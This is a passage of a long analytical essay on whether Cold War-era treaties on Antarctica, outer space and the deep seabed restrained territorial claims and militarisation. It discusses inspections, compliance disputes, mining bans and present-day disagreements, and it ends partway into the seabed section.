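By the 1950s Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom claimed parts of Antarctica. Their claims covered more than 80 percent of the continent, according to a volume from the National Academies Press. The Argentine, Chilean and British claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula, which points towards South America. In February 1952 an Argentine party at Hope Bay, on the Peninsula, fired a machine gun over the heads of a British team coming ashore.

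The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the seven claims, and each reserved the right to make its own. *Juridical Nature of the 1959 Treaty System*, a Soviet legal account published by the National Academies Press, bases the Soviet position partly on discovery, crediting Russian sailors with finding the continent first.

In 1948 the United States tried to internationalise Antarctica without the Soviet Union, which protested formally in 1950, according to a CIA report. American officials also considered claiming territory themselves. The CIA's secret estimate *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* tried to predict how the Soviet government would respond if the United States called a treaty conference, either after announcing claims or without making any. The United States called the conference without making a claim.

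The International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme in 1957 and 1958, brought scientists from twelve countries to Antarctica. It showed that they could work together, but it also left both superpowers with stations there, which either might later use to support a territorial claim. In May 1958 Eisenhower invited the other eleven countries to negotiate. The formal conference opened in Washington in October 1959, and the delegates signed the treaty about six weeks later.

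The scientific work also had a political purpose. The historian Peter Beck quotes an American official's view that the United States could not withdraw because uncommitted countries were watching whether it could lead an effort to "benefit all mankind". The passage continues, "Science is the shield behind which these activities are carried out." For this official, at least, serving mankind in Antarctica was a way of competing with the Soviet Union.

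### How the bargain worked

Four articles of *The Antarctic Treaty* were mainly responsible for keeping the Cold War off the continent. Only consultative parties, the treaty states with a vote, can send inspectors. A state has a vote if it was an original signatory or carries out substantial research in Antarctica.

| Article | Rule | Main exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
| I | No military measures, including bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests | Soldiers and military equipment may support research and other peaceful work |
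| IV | No new or larger territorial claims | Existing claims stand, and other states may go on rejecting them |
| V | No nuclear explosions and no disposal of radioactive waste | Reactors may power stations and ships |
| VII | Observers may enter any station at any time; states must give notice of expeditions, stations and military personnel | Observers may board ships only where they load or unload |

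Article IV let governments with incompatible positions sign the same text. Before the treaty, a claimant had to worry that a foreign station on its territory would become the basis for a rival claim, and that failing to protest would look like consent. The article's freeze on claims meant that claimants no longer had to answer every new station with a protest or a station of their own.

The article also protects each legal position separately, so states could sign without settling the dispute over sovereignty. Argentina could keep its claim to the Peninsula without Britain having to accept it. The two superpowers could go on rejecting both countries' claims while keeping whatever basis they had for claims of their own.

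The claimants did give up control over who operated on the land they claimed. In *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, former State Department official William Muntean argues that this is why they insisted on Articles I and V. Several of them lay close enough to Antarctica to fear an attack from it, or nuclear waste and weapons tests nearby. Article V bans "any" nuclear explosion, including the "peaceful" kind that India announced in 1974.

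Article VII went further than basic IAEA safeguards, which mostly cover declared sites. An Antarctic observer has "complete freedom of access at any time" to the whole continent and can also inspect from the air. The observers work for their own governments, since the treaty created no inspectorate. After its trouble with multinational inspections during the Korean War, the United States had insisted on being able to inspect alone. Article VIII makes observers answerable only to their own country's courts, which prevents a claimant from arresting an observer for entering territory it claims.

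Herman Phleger, the chief American negotiator, hoped that the inspections would also provide practice for agreements on nuclear testing, surprise attack and disarmament. Press and McGee (2026), in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System*, credit Article VII with preparing the way for inspections under the American–Soviet missile treaty of 1987 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Article VII was certainly a precedent, but it is hard to tell how much it contributed to the missile treaty, which came 28 years later. The Soviet Union continued to resist inspections on its own soil long after it had accepted them in Antarctica.

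### What inspectors found

CSIS counts 60 inspections between 1961 and February 2020. A single inspection can cover many sites, and Britain's eight covered 138. The United States carried out the most, with 17, including eight of the 13 before 1985.

New Zealand carried out the first inspection under the treaty in 1963, at two American stations. American observers followed in January 1964 in two groups, one of which visited French, New Zealand and Soviet stations, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had told them to bear in mind that every country active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative. *U.S. Observers Visit Mirny*, a New Zealand newspaper report in Papers Past, describes their flight to Vostok, a Soviet station 706 miles from the main American one. It was the first of three flights that were also carrying US Navy builders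 and equipment there to put up a 130-foot antenna for a joint study of cosmic rays.

Later visits were also polite. In 1980 an American team inspected six stations, including the Soviet one at Bellingshausen. Its leader reported no violation of "either the letter or spirit" of the treaty, and Scully's *Inspection of non-U.S. stations in Antarctica* describes a warm welcome at all six. In January 1989 New Zealand and Britain sent a joint team to Bellingshausen and the American station at Palmer on the same tour.

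The Soviet Union used its own right of inspection much less. A photograph held by Antarctica NZ shows an official Soviet inspection team outside New Zealand's Scott Base, so the Soviet Union sent inspectors at least once. CSIS suggests that Soviet leaders were reluctant because they opposed inspections everywhere else. In 2012 Russia and the United States carried out two joint inspections. TASS reported that on the first they visited Italian, French–Italian and New Zealand stations and found that these complied with the treaty. The joint inspections were a sign of good relations, but the two countries were not inspecting each other.

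Some evidence suggests that the prospect of inspection changed what the superpowers brought to Antarctica. In the early 1960s Owen, an American official, recorded in *Inspection under Antarctic Treaty* that US Navy ships likely to be inspected were carrying only code equipment that foreigners could safely see, so the Navy evidently expected real inspections.

Article I did not require the armed forces to leave. Scully's five-person team in 1980 included two naval officers and travelled on a Coast Guard icebreaker and its helicopters. In 2020, Muntean's team found military personnel at the Italian and South Korean stations, but no weapons, military equipment or explosives at any of the three stations it visited.

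These results are good evidence that nobody has built a large base or stored missiles in Antarctica, but weaker evidence about anything small or with both civilian and military uses. Muntean's team gave the first station it inspected about 36 hours' notice, as a courtesy and for safety. Bad weather and high costs keep inspections rare, and Press and McGee note that some facilities have never had one. No inspector visited Molodezhnaya, a Russian station, between 1983 and 2020, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections*.

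Governments have a worse record on reporting. Article VII requires them to give notice of their expeditions and of any military personnel or equipment they send. CSIS found that only 10 of the 29 consultative parties had filed a report in each of the ten years before the 2023 meeting. China filed none between 2017 and 2022, and almost no country reports its military personnel and equipment.

### Was there anything to fight over?

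A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that the treaty restrained anyone, on the grounds that neither superpower had a reason to bring the Cold War to Antarctica. The continent had no permanent population and no mines. It was far from both superpowers, and ships had to get through sea ice to resupply a base there. A government that wanted to threaten its rival could do so more cheaply from almost anywhere else.

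This is probably right about missiles and bomber bases. It is less convincing about territory, because governments competed for Antarctic land before 1959 even though it had little practical use. Argentina was willing to open fire, and the United States seriously considered making claims. If it had, the Soviet Union would have had an obvious reason to make its own. Article IV ruled out that contest.

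The Falklands War tested the treaty more than anything between the superpowers did. In 1982 Argentina and Britain fought over islands north of the treaty area while both still claimed the Antarctic Peninsula. Neither extended the war to the Peninsula or left the treaty. The season also helps to explain why the fighting didn't spread, since it ran into the southern winter, when a campaign on the Peninsula would have been extremely difficult.

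### The mining convention and the ban

The sceptical reading also suggests that cooperation should have broken down once Antarctica looked valuable. The 1980s were a rough test of this, after high oil prices drew attention to what might lie under the ice and seabed. The treaty has no rule on mining, and Article IV made one difficult to write, because a mining licence normally comes from whoever owns the land.

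The consultative parties spent six years negotiating a minerals convention, which they adopted in Wellington in June 1988. It would have allowed mining if new international bodies, in which claimants were guaranteed representation, judged the environmental risk acceptable. The convention could not take effect without the claimant states. Australia and France, both claimants, announced in 1989 that they would not join, and it never entered into force.

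In October 1991 the parties instead signed the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), usually called the Madrid Protocol. It bans all mineral activity except scientific research and took effect in January 1998. Press and McGee give environmental groups a significant part of the credit. The ban has no expiry date, although people sometimes say it ends in 2048. From that year any consultative party may call a conference to review the ban, but it continues unless states have agreed on binding rules for mining.

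The parties had negotiated a way to share out the minerals and then gave it up, which is more than one would expect on the sceptical reading. But no company was ready to mine in Antarctica at a profit, then or since. Governments gave up income they might never have had, and nobody knows whether the ban would survive the discovery of a deposit that was profitable to extract.

Russian ships have carried out seismic surveys in Antarctic waters, using sound waves to map the rock beneath the seabed. Russia calls this science, which the protocol permits, but critics suspect that it is looking for oil and gas. The same data can serve either purpose, so whether a survey is lawful depends largely on why a government ordered it, which an inspector on the ship could not measure.

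### Malaysia's complaint

In 1983, while the consultative parties were negotiating over minerals in private, a group of developing states led by Malaysia challenged their authority by placing the "Question of Antarctica" on the agenda of the UN General Assembly. The treaty's preamble referred to all mankind, but fewer than twenty governments made the decisions under it. Malaysia argued that the continent should be a common heritage under the United Nations, like the deep seabed, with any proceeds shared. Malaysia and its allies also objected that South Africa, then under apartheid, had a vote as an original signatory while most of Africa had none.

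The consultative parties replied that the treaty was open, since Article XIII lets any UN member join and Article IX gives a vote to any treaty party that does substantial research in Antarctica. This meant, they argued, that the countries that knew the continent and worked there made the decisions. They added that the treaty benefited everyone by keeping Antarctica peaceful and free of nuclear weapons, and that replacing it would reopen the dispute over sovereignty. From 1985 most of them refused to take part in General Assembly votes on the subject.

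Sovereignty is a strong objection to treating Antarctica as the common heritage of humankind. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Re-emergence of Common Heritage of Humankind* concludes that the seven territorial claims there make it impossible to apply the principle at all.

The argument that the treaty was open is only partly convincing. Joining is easy, but a vote requires an Antarctic research programme, which many governments cannot afford. Brazil and India gained the right to vote in 1983 and China in 1985, which made the voting group less Western and less wealthy. Today 29 of the treaty's 58 parties have a vote. In May 2026 these voting members, known as consultative parties, failed to agree on giving votes to Canada, Belarus and Turkey.

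The Madrid Protocol's ban on mining removed much of the original dispute, because it left no proceeds to share. Malaysia sent an observer to the 26th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting by invitation and joined the treaty in 2011 as a non-voting party. The complaint about secrecy has lasted longer, since the meetings are still closed to journalists. Walters (2026) reported in *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* that the parties released their minutes faster than ever before in June 2026, after pressure from Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea.

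### Stations, penguins and krill

China has the fastest-growing presence in Antarctica. Its fifth station, Qinling, opened in February 2024, and some American and Australian analysts worry that equipment at such stations could serve China's armed forces. Muntean's team inspected the site in 2020, during construction, and found no violation. Telescopes and satellite receivers are difficult to judge because an inspector can see an antenna without learning who uses its data. The same doubt applies to American ground equipment for GPS.

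The sharpest disagreements now concern wildlife. The 48th consultative meeting, in Hiroshima, ended on 21 May 2026 without making emperor penguins a specially protected species, although Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* describes overwhelming support for the idea. Every consultative party must approve a measure, and China and Russia did not. The meeting's chairman said in The Straits Times' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* (2026) that China accepted the birds were at risk but called the new status premature.

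A separate body, the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources, manages fishing and also decides by consensus. In 2009 its members promised a network of marine reserves across the Southern Ocean, but they have created only two, the second in 2016. At their meeting in October 2026, China and Russia again blocked a reserve of 456,000 square kilometres that Argentina and Chile had proposed near the Peninsula. It was the tenth year in a row without a new reserve (Heath 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). Argentina and Chile both claim the land beside these waters, and the fact that they now draft proposals together is good evidence that Article IV has worked.

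Unlike Antarctic minerals, krill already make money. These small crustaceans go into fish feed and omega-3 supplements, and the annual catch rose from about 126,000 tonnes in 2009 to the full limit of 620,000 tonnes in 2025, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules* (2026). Countries still cooperate on krill, but not enough to keep up with the fishery. The catch limit still works, and reaching it ended the season early in 2025 and 2026. But a rule that spread the catch over several areas, to leave enough food for whales, seals and penguins, lapsed in 2024 because China and Russia refused to renew it (Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy, *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty*, 2024).

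Consensus therefore keeps existing rules in place, as long as they have no end date. One unwilling state can prevent the mining ban from being lifted, and in 2026 Norway could not get the krill limit raised. A measure that expires can be renewed only if everyone agrees again. China has now proposed its own reserve in the Cosmonauts Sea and wants to rewrite the general rules for reserves. According to Daily Maverick's *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* (2026), the proposed reserve would end after 20 years unless all 27 members agreed to renew, amend or replace it.

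## Did the Outer Space Treaty restrain the superpowers in space?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 restrained the superpowers slightly, mostly from things neither badly wanted to do. As far as anyone knows, no country has stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit, and the United States claimed no territory when its astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969. But the treaty did not restrict spy satellites or stop either side from developing weapons to destroy satellites. It probably helped most by giving each government less reason to fear that the other would put bombs in orbit or claim the Moon first.

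### Nuclear explosions in space

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Some American scientists worried more about the rocket than the satellite, because it showed that Soviet missiles might soon reach other continents. Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, proposed defending against such missiles by exploding a nuclear bomb high above the Earth. The explosion would release electrons, the Earth's magnetic field would trap them, and the resulting shell of radiation might disable missiles that flew through it. The United States secretly exploded three bombs in space in August and September 1958 to test the idea. The electrons became trapped much as Christofilos had predicted, according to *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy (Buono, 2025).

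A much larger test, Starfish Prime, followed on 9 July 1962, when the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb about 248 miles above the Pacific. On Oahu, Hawaii, about 900 miles away, streetlamps went out and burglar alarms went off. The explosion also added a layer of radiation to the belts around the Earth, and this radiation damaged the solar cells of at least six satellites. One was Soviet, one was Britain's first satellite, and the rest were American.

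The Soviet Union carried out four nuclear tests of its own in space in 1961 and 1962. One, over Kazakhstan, sent a surge through 350 miles of telephone line and started a fire that burned down a power plant.

These tests gave both governments a selfish reason to stop. Radiation from a nuclear explosion in orbit damages any satellite that passes through it, including satellites belonging to the country that caused the explosion. President Kennedy had also promised to send astronauts to the Moon, and less than a month after Starfish Prime he asked officials whether more tests might "make a lunar journey prohibitive". In 1963 the superpowers agreed to a treaty that banned nuclear tests in space, in the atmosphere and under water.

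A bomb stationed in orbit would be less accurate than a missile fired from the ground, and its satellite would have to carry enough fuel to slow the bomb down and drop it out of orbit. Its advantages seemed to be that it could pass over almost any country and was hard to attack. In 1955 the National Security Council had already judged that a satellite would "always be a poor choice" for attacking targets on Earth. In 1958 the deputy secretary of defense forbade the Air Force to include orbital bombing in its plans.

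Not everyone agreed. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, thought that bombs in orbit might make a surprise attack on the United States less tempting, because the attacker could not be sure of destroying them all. The Soviet leader, Khrushchev, boasted that the rockets that had launched cosmonauts could carry "other loads" to any place on Earth.

### What the United States wanted to protect

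American officials cared far more about satellites that took photographs. The Soviet Union was a closed country, and reconnaissance from orbit was one of the few ways to count its missiles. No government had objected when Sputnik flew over its territory, which suggested that satellites might not need permission to fly over other countries. But this was a fairly weak legal basis for a spy programme, and Soviet diplomats were pressing to outlaw spying from orbit.

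In May 1962, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (1962) told Kennedy's senior officials that the talks on disarmament and space raised the question of whether certain uses of space, particularly satellite reconnaissance, were legitimate. That July, the government's *Report by the Committee on Satellite Reconnaissance Policy* (1962), reproduced by the Marshall Institute, found "no settled regime of law" for activities in space and warned that many people might take the UN's 1961 resolution on the peaceful uses of space to rule out all military uses.

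The National Security Council discussed reconnaissance satellites on 10 July 1962, the day after Starfish Prime. The Office of the Historian's *Record of Action at the 502d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) sets out the recommended policy, which was to treat space as free, like the high seas, and to avoid any suggestion that spying from orbit was not peaceful. Officials were to call the satellites "observation" or "photographic" satellites where they could. The United States would accept a definition of peaceful use only if it allowed "unlimited observation", and would refuse general inspection of satellites before launch, except perhaps under specific disarmament agreements.

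The same document supported a ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit, so American officials were willing well before the treaty talks to give up orbital bombs, which they doubted they needed, but not reconnaissance.

In October 1963, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals*, General Hamlett said the Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep the right to put small nuclear weapons in orbit. He accepted that deploying them would mean withdrawing from the arrangement then under discussion.

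### From resolutions to a treaty

The superpowers agreed on general principles before binding rules. In December 1961 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1721, which applied international law to space, rejected national claims there and encouraged countries to report their launches. On 17 October 1963 the Assembly called on states not to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the United States supported this resolution despite its lack of verification provisions. American officials thought their own tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit well enough.

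A binding treaty became more urgent as a Moon landing came closer. In December 1965 Arthur Goldberg, by then the American ambassador to the United Nations, told the General Assembly that the world would need one within a few years. Less than six weeks later a Soviet spacecraft made the first soft landing on the Moon. The State Department worried that a crewed landing might come before countries agreed not to claim territory, and warned in a position paper that such claims "would extend existing conflicts beyond the confines of earth".

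President Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May 1966, borrowing from the Antarctic Treaty and the UN resolutions. Both superpowers submitted drafts on 16 June. Goldberg later recalled that the two sides were in 80 percent agreement when talks opened in Geneva in July. The American draft covered only celestial bodies, but the United States quickly accepted the Soviet proposal to cover all of space, which did not interfere with any American plans there.

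One of the two harder disputes Buono identifies was over inspecting bases on the Moon. The United States wanted access at all times, as in Antarctica. The Soviet Union would accept visits only on a reciprocal basis, which it said would protect a base's crew and equipment from unsafe interruptions. American negotiators suspected that if the Soviet Union never inspected anyone else's bases, it would claim the right to keep everyone out of its own.

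The other dispute was over tracking stations on Earth. Spacecraft pass out of range of their own country, so both superpowers needed stations abroad. The Soviet Union proposed that any country that let one signatory use a station must offer the others the same access. Secretary of State Rusk replied that the United States could not give away access to other countries' land. Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which had tracking-station agreements with the United States, also objected.

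Each side eventually gave way on one of these issues. The Soviet Union dropped its demand for equal access to tracking stations, and the United States accepted reciprocity and advance notice for visits on the Moon. Johnson announced the agreed text on 8 December 1966, and the General Assembly endorsed it on 19 December, according to the U.S. State Department.

### What Article IV bans

The weapons rules are all in Article IV of the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. The article's first paragraph covers all of space, and its second only the Moon and other celestial bodies.

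| Activity | In orbit or elsewhere in open space | On the Moon and other celestial bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Stationing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction | Banned | Banned |
| Stationing conventional weapons | Not mentioned | Hard to square with use "exclusively for peaceful purposes" |
| Testing weapons | Not mentioned | Banned for every type of weapon |
| Military bases and manoeuvres | Not mentioned | Banned |
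| Satellite reconnaissance | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Soldiers | Not mentioned | Allowed for research and other peaceful purposes |

In orbit, the article bans only placing or stationing the weapons. A ballistic missile with a nuclear warhead spends part of its flight in space, but it falls back to Earth without going into orbit, so the article does not prohibit it. The article also does not stop a country from building an orbital bomb and storing it on Earth.

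The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes that the treaty never defines "weapons of mass destruction", a term people usually take to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The treaty probably does not ban all weapons in space, although the same source reports that some analysts read its many references to peaceful purposes that way. The negotiators wrote "exclusively for peaceful purposes" into the rule for celestial bodies but left it out of the rule for orbit. India's delegation also complained during the talks that it was "disastrous" for the draft not to cover conventional weapons, which it would have had no reason to do if the draft already banned them.

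Spy satellites also escaped restriction, because the treaty does not define "peaceful". The United States could go on arguing that photographing another country from orbit was peaceful and lawful. Guidance for American diplomats, found in a document from the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, compared this photography to observation from the high seas.

An opinion article in The Space Review, *Why the vagueness of the Outer Space Treaty was a strategically calculated move*, argues that governments left terms open so they could interpret them to suit their own interests. The 1962 American policy supports this for the word "peaceful". The argument is less convincing for the treaty as a whole, because the bans on lunar bases and territorial claims are fairly clear.

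### Checking compliance without inspectors

The treaty created no inspectorate, and nobody has a right to examine a satellite in orbit. Article XII opens stations and vehicles on celestial bodies to visitors from other treaty states, but only reciprocally and after reasonable notice. This right is weaker than the Antarctic right to enter any station at any time, and no country has yet built a lunar base to inspect.

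In spring 1967, Cyrus Vance, a senior official, told senators considering the treaty that the Soviet Union could put a few nuclear weapons in orbit without being noticed, but that so few would not be a significant threat. This was a reasonable answer if orbital bombs only added to a large arsenal of ordinary missiles. A government would then need many orbital bombs to change the balance, and many launches would be hard to hide. In a 1963 discussion among American officials, someone had similarly said there would be reason to worry if 100 to 500 objects appeared in orbit.

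The argument is weaker for a single bomb meant to destroy satellites. Starfish Prime had shown how much damage one explosion could do. The United States had launched twelve Vela satellites to detect nuclear explosions in space, but they could reveal a hidden bomb only after it exploded.

General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Senate that the treaty would probably double military efforts in space. He said the United States would need more reconnaissance to check that the Soviet Union was complying, and more research on anti-satellite weapons to counter the conventional weapons that the treaty still allowed. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to none on 25 April.

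Article IX provides for consultation instead of inspection. A state that has reason to believe its planned activity could cause "potentially harmful interference" with others must consult them before going ahead. Other states may also ask for consultations. But the state planning the activity judges for itself whether it has such a reason, and Article IX does not require it to cancel the project if talks fail. A state can also leave the treaty on a year's notice.

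### The missile that almost went into orbit

The Soviet Union tested the limits of Article IV almost immediately. On 25 January 1967, two days before the treaty was signed, it carried out the first fully successful test of a "fractional orbital bombardment system", a missile that could enter a low orbit, then brake and drop its warhead before completing a full orbit.

A fractional-orbit missile was harder to detect than an ordinary intercontinental missile, but less accurate. An ordinary missile climbed 600 miles or more, so radar could detect it from far away. A fractional-orbit missile could fly at about 125 miles and approach the United States from the south, while the main American warning radars faced north.

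In November 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, announced the tests and said they did not break the treaty, because the missile did not complete an orbit. Some officials at NASA and the State Department thought the tests clearly violated it. McNamara's argument is questionable, since an object can be in orbit without completing a full circuit. But the missiles tested carried no nuclear warheads, and Article IV bans placing objects in orbit only if they carry weapons of mass destruction. The tests were therefore probably lawful even if the missiles did enter orbit.

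An attack with the same missile would have been harder to defend legally, though by then the countries would have been at war. American officials also had a practical reason not to allege a violation. One warned that accusations they could not prove would damage the treaty's standing around the world.

The Soviet Union stopped testing the system in 1971, for a reason other than the treaty, according to a 1991 Russian military report that Buono cites. The United States had no effective missile defence in the 1970s, so the Soviet Union had less need for a missile designed to get around one.

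### Anti-satellite weapons and missile defence

For a few years after 1967, military competition in space seemed to slow. In June 1969 the Pentagon cancelled its Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a military space station. Buono reports that it cut spending on military space operations from $6 billion in 1969 to $3.8 billion in 1975. In 1972 the superpowers agreed not to interfere with satellites that monitored arms-control agreements, which gave some spy satellites the explicit protection that the Outer Space Treaty had not given them.

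The treaty was probably not the main cause of the cuts. The war in Vietnam was expensive, and the armed forces had not found much for soldiers to do in orbit. The slowdown ended once satellites became more useful in war. The Soviet Union resumed anti-satellite tests in late 1975 and carried out thirteen over the next six years. American spending on the programme for anti-satellite weapons, satellite surveillance and satellite protection rose from $100,000 in 1974 to more than $41 million in 1978. None of this broke Article IV, as long as nobody stationed nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space.

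The two governments began negotiating a separate limit in June 1978 but could not agree on which weapons to include. Almost any long-range missile, missile interceptor or powerful laser might destroy a satellite, so a complete ban would have affected dozens of other military programmes. The United States was also behind in this technology and did not want to freeze the Soviet lead. Three rounds of talks produced no agreement, and relations worsened when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

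In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to stop nuclear missiles with defences that would include weapons in space. Article IV affected the proposed weapons differently:

- **Brilliant Pebbles** would have put thousands of interceptors in orbit to destroy missiles soon after launch. Article IV does not prohibit interceptors of this kind if they carry no weapon of mass destruction.
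- **Project Excalibur** would have used a nuclear explosion to power X-ray lasers. Keeping such a device in orbit would have been very hard to reconcile with the ban on nuclear weapons there.

The Soviet Union objected to Reagan's plan while working on orbital weapons itself. A few months after the failed disarmament summit at Reykjavik in October 1986, it launched a demonstration model of Skif, a platform intended to carry a laser that could shoot down satellites. The model malfunctioned after separating from its rocket and fell towards the Pacific. The treaty would not have banned Skif even in orbit, because its laser was not a weapon of mass destruction.

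By 1991 the armed forces used satellites for much more than watching missiles. In the Gulf War, sixteen American navigation satellites helped troops cross the desert and direct artillery. This made satellites more valuable targets, but there was still no treaty banning conventional weapons against them. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile. Two years later an American and a Russian satellite collided by accident, scattering large clouds of debris in their former orbits. The Outer Space Treaty had rules on consultation and contamination, but none required a country to limit debris.

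### Two verdicts on the treaty

The historian Walter McDougall, writing during the debate over Reagan's plan, called the treaty "all show and no substance" for keeping weapons out of space. He mocked diplomats for talking as if they had prevented armed astronauts from fighting a colonial war on the Moon. The political scientist Everett Dolman considers it a "slick diplomatic maneuver" that gained the United States time and checked Soviet expansion. Buono reports both views.

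The lunar rules are the most open to this criticism. A base on the Moon would have been enormously expensive, and a missile fired from there would have taken far longer to arrive than one fired from Earth. The Chicago Tribune noted at the time that there was nothing to gain from a military installation there. The treaty did not slow the Moon race either. Both countries went on developing their rockets, and the United States won in July 1969. But the treaty did not prohibit racing, and Article II barred the winner from claiming territory on the basis of a landing.

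Buono accepts much of the sceptics' case but still regards the treaty as a diplomatic success. He argues that it turned a decade of speeches and non-binding resolutions into law that opponents of space weapons could later appeal to. He also adopts General Wheeler's argument to the Senate that world opinion would make a government more reluctant to break a treaty than to start a weapons programme that no treaty prohibited. He calls the treaty a compromise that did little to slow conventional weapons, and does not claim that it demilitarised space.

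His view fits orbital bombs better than McDougall's does. Both sides had some interest in these weapons, though not much. The Joint Chiefs had wanted to keep the option of putting nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Soviet Union spent years developing a missile that came close to doing so. A policy paper published by the Office of the Historian recommended that the United States avoid deploying such weapons "so long as the USSR refrains". If both governments thought this way, each needed some assurance about the other, and the treaty gave them a clear rule for judging violations. It may have helped to keep orbit free of nuclear weapons even though neither side had to give up a weapon it valued.

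No one can measure how much the treaty helped. The UN General Assembly had already asked states to show the same restraint in its 1963 resolution, and orbital bombs would have remained a poor use of money without any treaty. Historian Hal Brands argues that the agreement created an atmosphere that made later arms treaties possible. The timing is consistent with this, but negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty were already under way, and both superpowers had their own reasons to want that treaty.

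### Who had a say in the treaty

Another criticism is that few countries took part in writing the treaty. In 1966 the UN's space committee had 28 members, largely chosen by the superpowers, while the UN itself had about 120. Its meetings sometimes moved between New York and Geneva at a few weeks' notice, which was hard on small delegations. Chad was a member but missed every session that year. An Indian delegate wrote a full alternative treaty in July, but Lebanon's delegate persuaded him not to submit it because it might upset the American–Soviet talks.

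The American and Soviet negotiators also agreed to keep their progress secret. The New York Times printed the finished text on 9 December 1966, several days before the General Assembly's political committee received it. By then, most governments could approve the treaty but had no realistic chance to change it.

Buono gives developing countries more credit. Brazil's delegation successfully pressed to move the benefit clause into Article I. The countries that hosted tracking stations helped defeat the Soviet demand for equal access. Liberia's president, William Tubman, proposed halting space exploration for up to ten years, arguing that poor countries would share in any catastrophe the space powers caused.

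These accounts are compatible, because the outsiders had much more influence over the treaty's wording than over the superpowers' military plans. They won a promise that space would benefit all countries, but not the ban on conventional weapons that India wanted or the moratorium that Tubman proposed. The treaty calls the use of space the "province of all mankind" and opens it to every country, but countries did not have an equal say in writing the rules.

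### Mining the Moon

The treaty's rule against owning territory now matters because companies hope to extract and sell material from the Moon, a prospect that was still remote in 1966. The treaty has no provision on mining.

The United States has acted on the view that commercial extraction is allowed. In 2015 Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which covers the extraction of space resources by companies. The 2020 executive order that rejected the label "global commons" reflected the same view. The Artemis Accords, also from 2020, set out a framework for the NASA-led programme to return people to the Moon and, as The Space Review notes, reaffirm the principles of the 1967 treaty. Governments can therefore support both mining and the treaty, provided they distinguish owning extracted material from owning the ground.

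Russia rejects that distinction, and the treaty has no court or agency to settle the matter. Article XV lets states amend the treaty, but an amendment binds only those that accept it, so a majority could not impose a mining rule on the United States or any other country that refused.

A Finnish company has already agreed to buy helium-3, a rare form of helium, from the Moon, although the dispute over lunar mining is unsettled. Bluefors, which makes very cold refrigerators for quantum computers, signed a contract potentially worth $300 million with Interlune, an American company that plans to mine the helium-3. Extracting it there remains technically difficult. Article VI makes the United States responsible for authorising and supervising Interlune's work, so a dispute over its mine would also be a dispute between governments.

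## Did calling the deep seabed common heritage stop states from claiming it?

No state claims any part of the deep seabed as its territory, and for about thirty years almost every government that wanted mining rights there applied to an international body instead of issuing its own licences. The common heritage principle deserves some credit, but few governments had much reason to break it, because no company had shown that it could mine the deep seabed at a profit. The United States never joined the treaty that sets out the principle, and since April 2025 it has been preparing to license mining on its own authority.

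### Pardo's two fears

In a speech to the General Assembly's First Committee on 1 November 1967, Arvid Pardo warned that the great powers might build military installations on the ocean floor, and that the few countries with the right technology might divide up its minerals. He was most interested in nodules, potato-sized lumps containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese that lie loose on the seabed, often about 4,000 metres down. He relied on estimates by John Mero, an American mining engineer, which later proved far too optimistic.

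The law of the time did little to prevent a rush to claim the seabed. Under a 1958 convention, a coastal state had rights over the seabed off its shores to a depth of 200 metres, or further out if it could exploit the resources there. Read literally, the convention let a state's rights spread across the ocean floor as its technology improved.

Pardo proposed a treaty that would keep the deep seabed peaceful and closed to national claims, with a new agency to run it as trustee for all countries. He estimated that an agency founded in 1970 could be earning about $6 billion a year by 1975, and he wanted most of that money to go to poor countries. He did not want the United Nations itself in charge because, he said, the countries able to mine would hardly accept a body in which Malta had as many votes as the United States or the Soviet Union. Voting power became one of the main American objections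 fifteen years later.

At first the United States was fairly sympathetic to the common heritage principle, but it would not accept a duty to wait for an international regime before exploiting the seabed. President Johnson said in July 1966 that the ocean floor must remain "the legacy of all human beings", and in 1970 President Nixon proposed that states give up their claims to the seabed beyond a depth of 200 metres. That December the United States voted for Resolution 2749, the common heritage declaration, which passed by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. A year earlier, though, it had voted against a resolution telling states not to exploit the seabed until there was an international regime, which passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions.

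### Weapons on the seabed

The superpowers dealt with Pardo's fear of military use separately and much faster. In March 1969 the Soviet Union proposed banning all military use of the seabed beyond twelve miles from the coast. The United States wanted to ban only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, because a complete ban would have endangered the chains of microphones it had laid on the ocean floor to listen for Soviet submarines.

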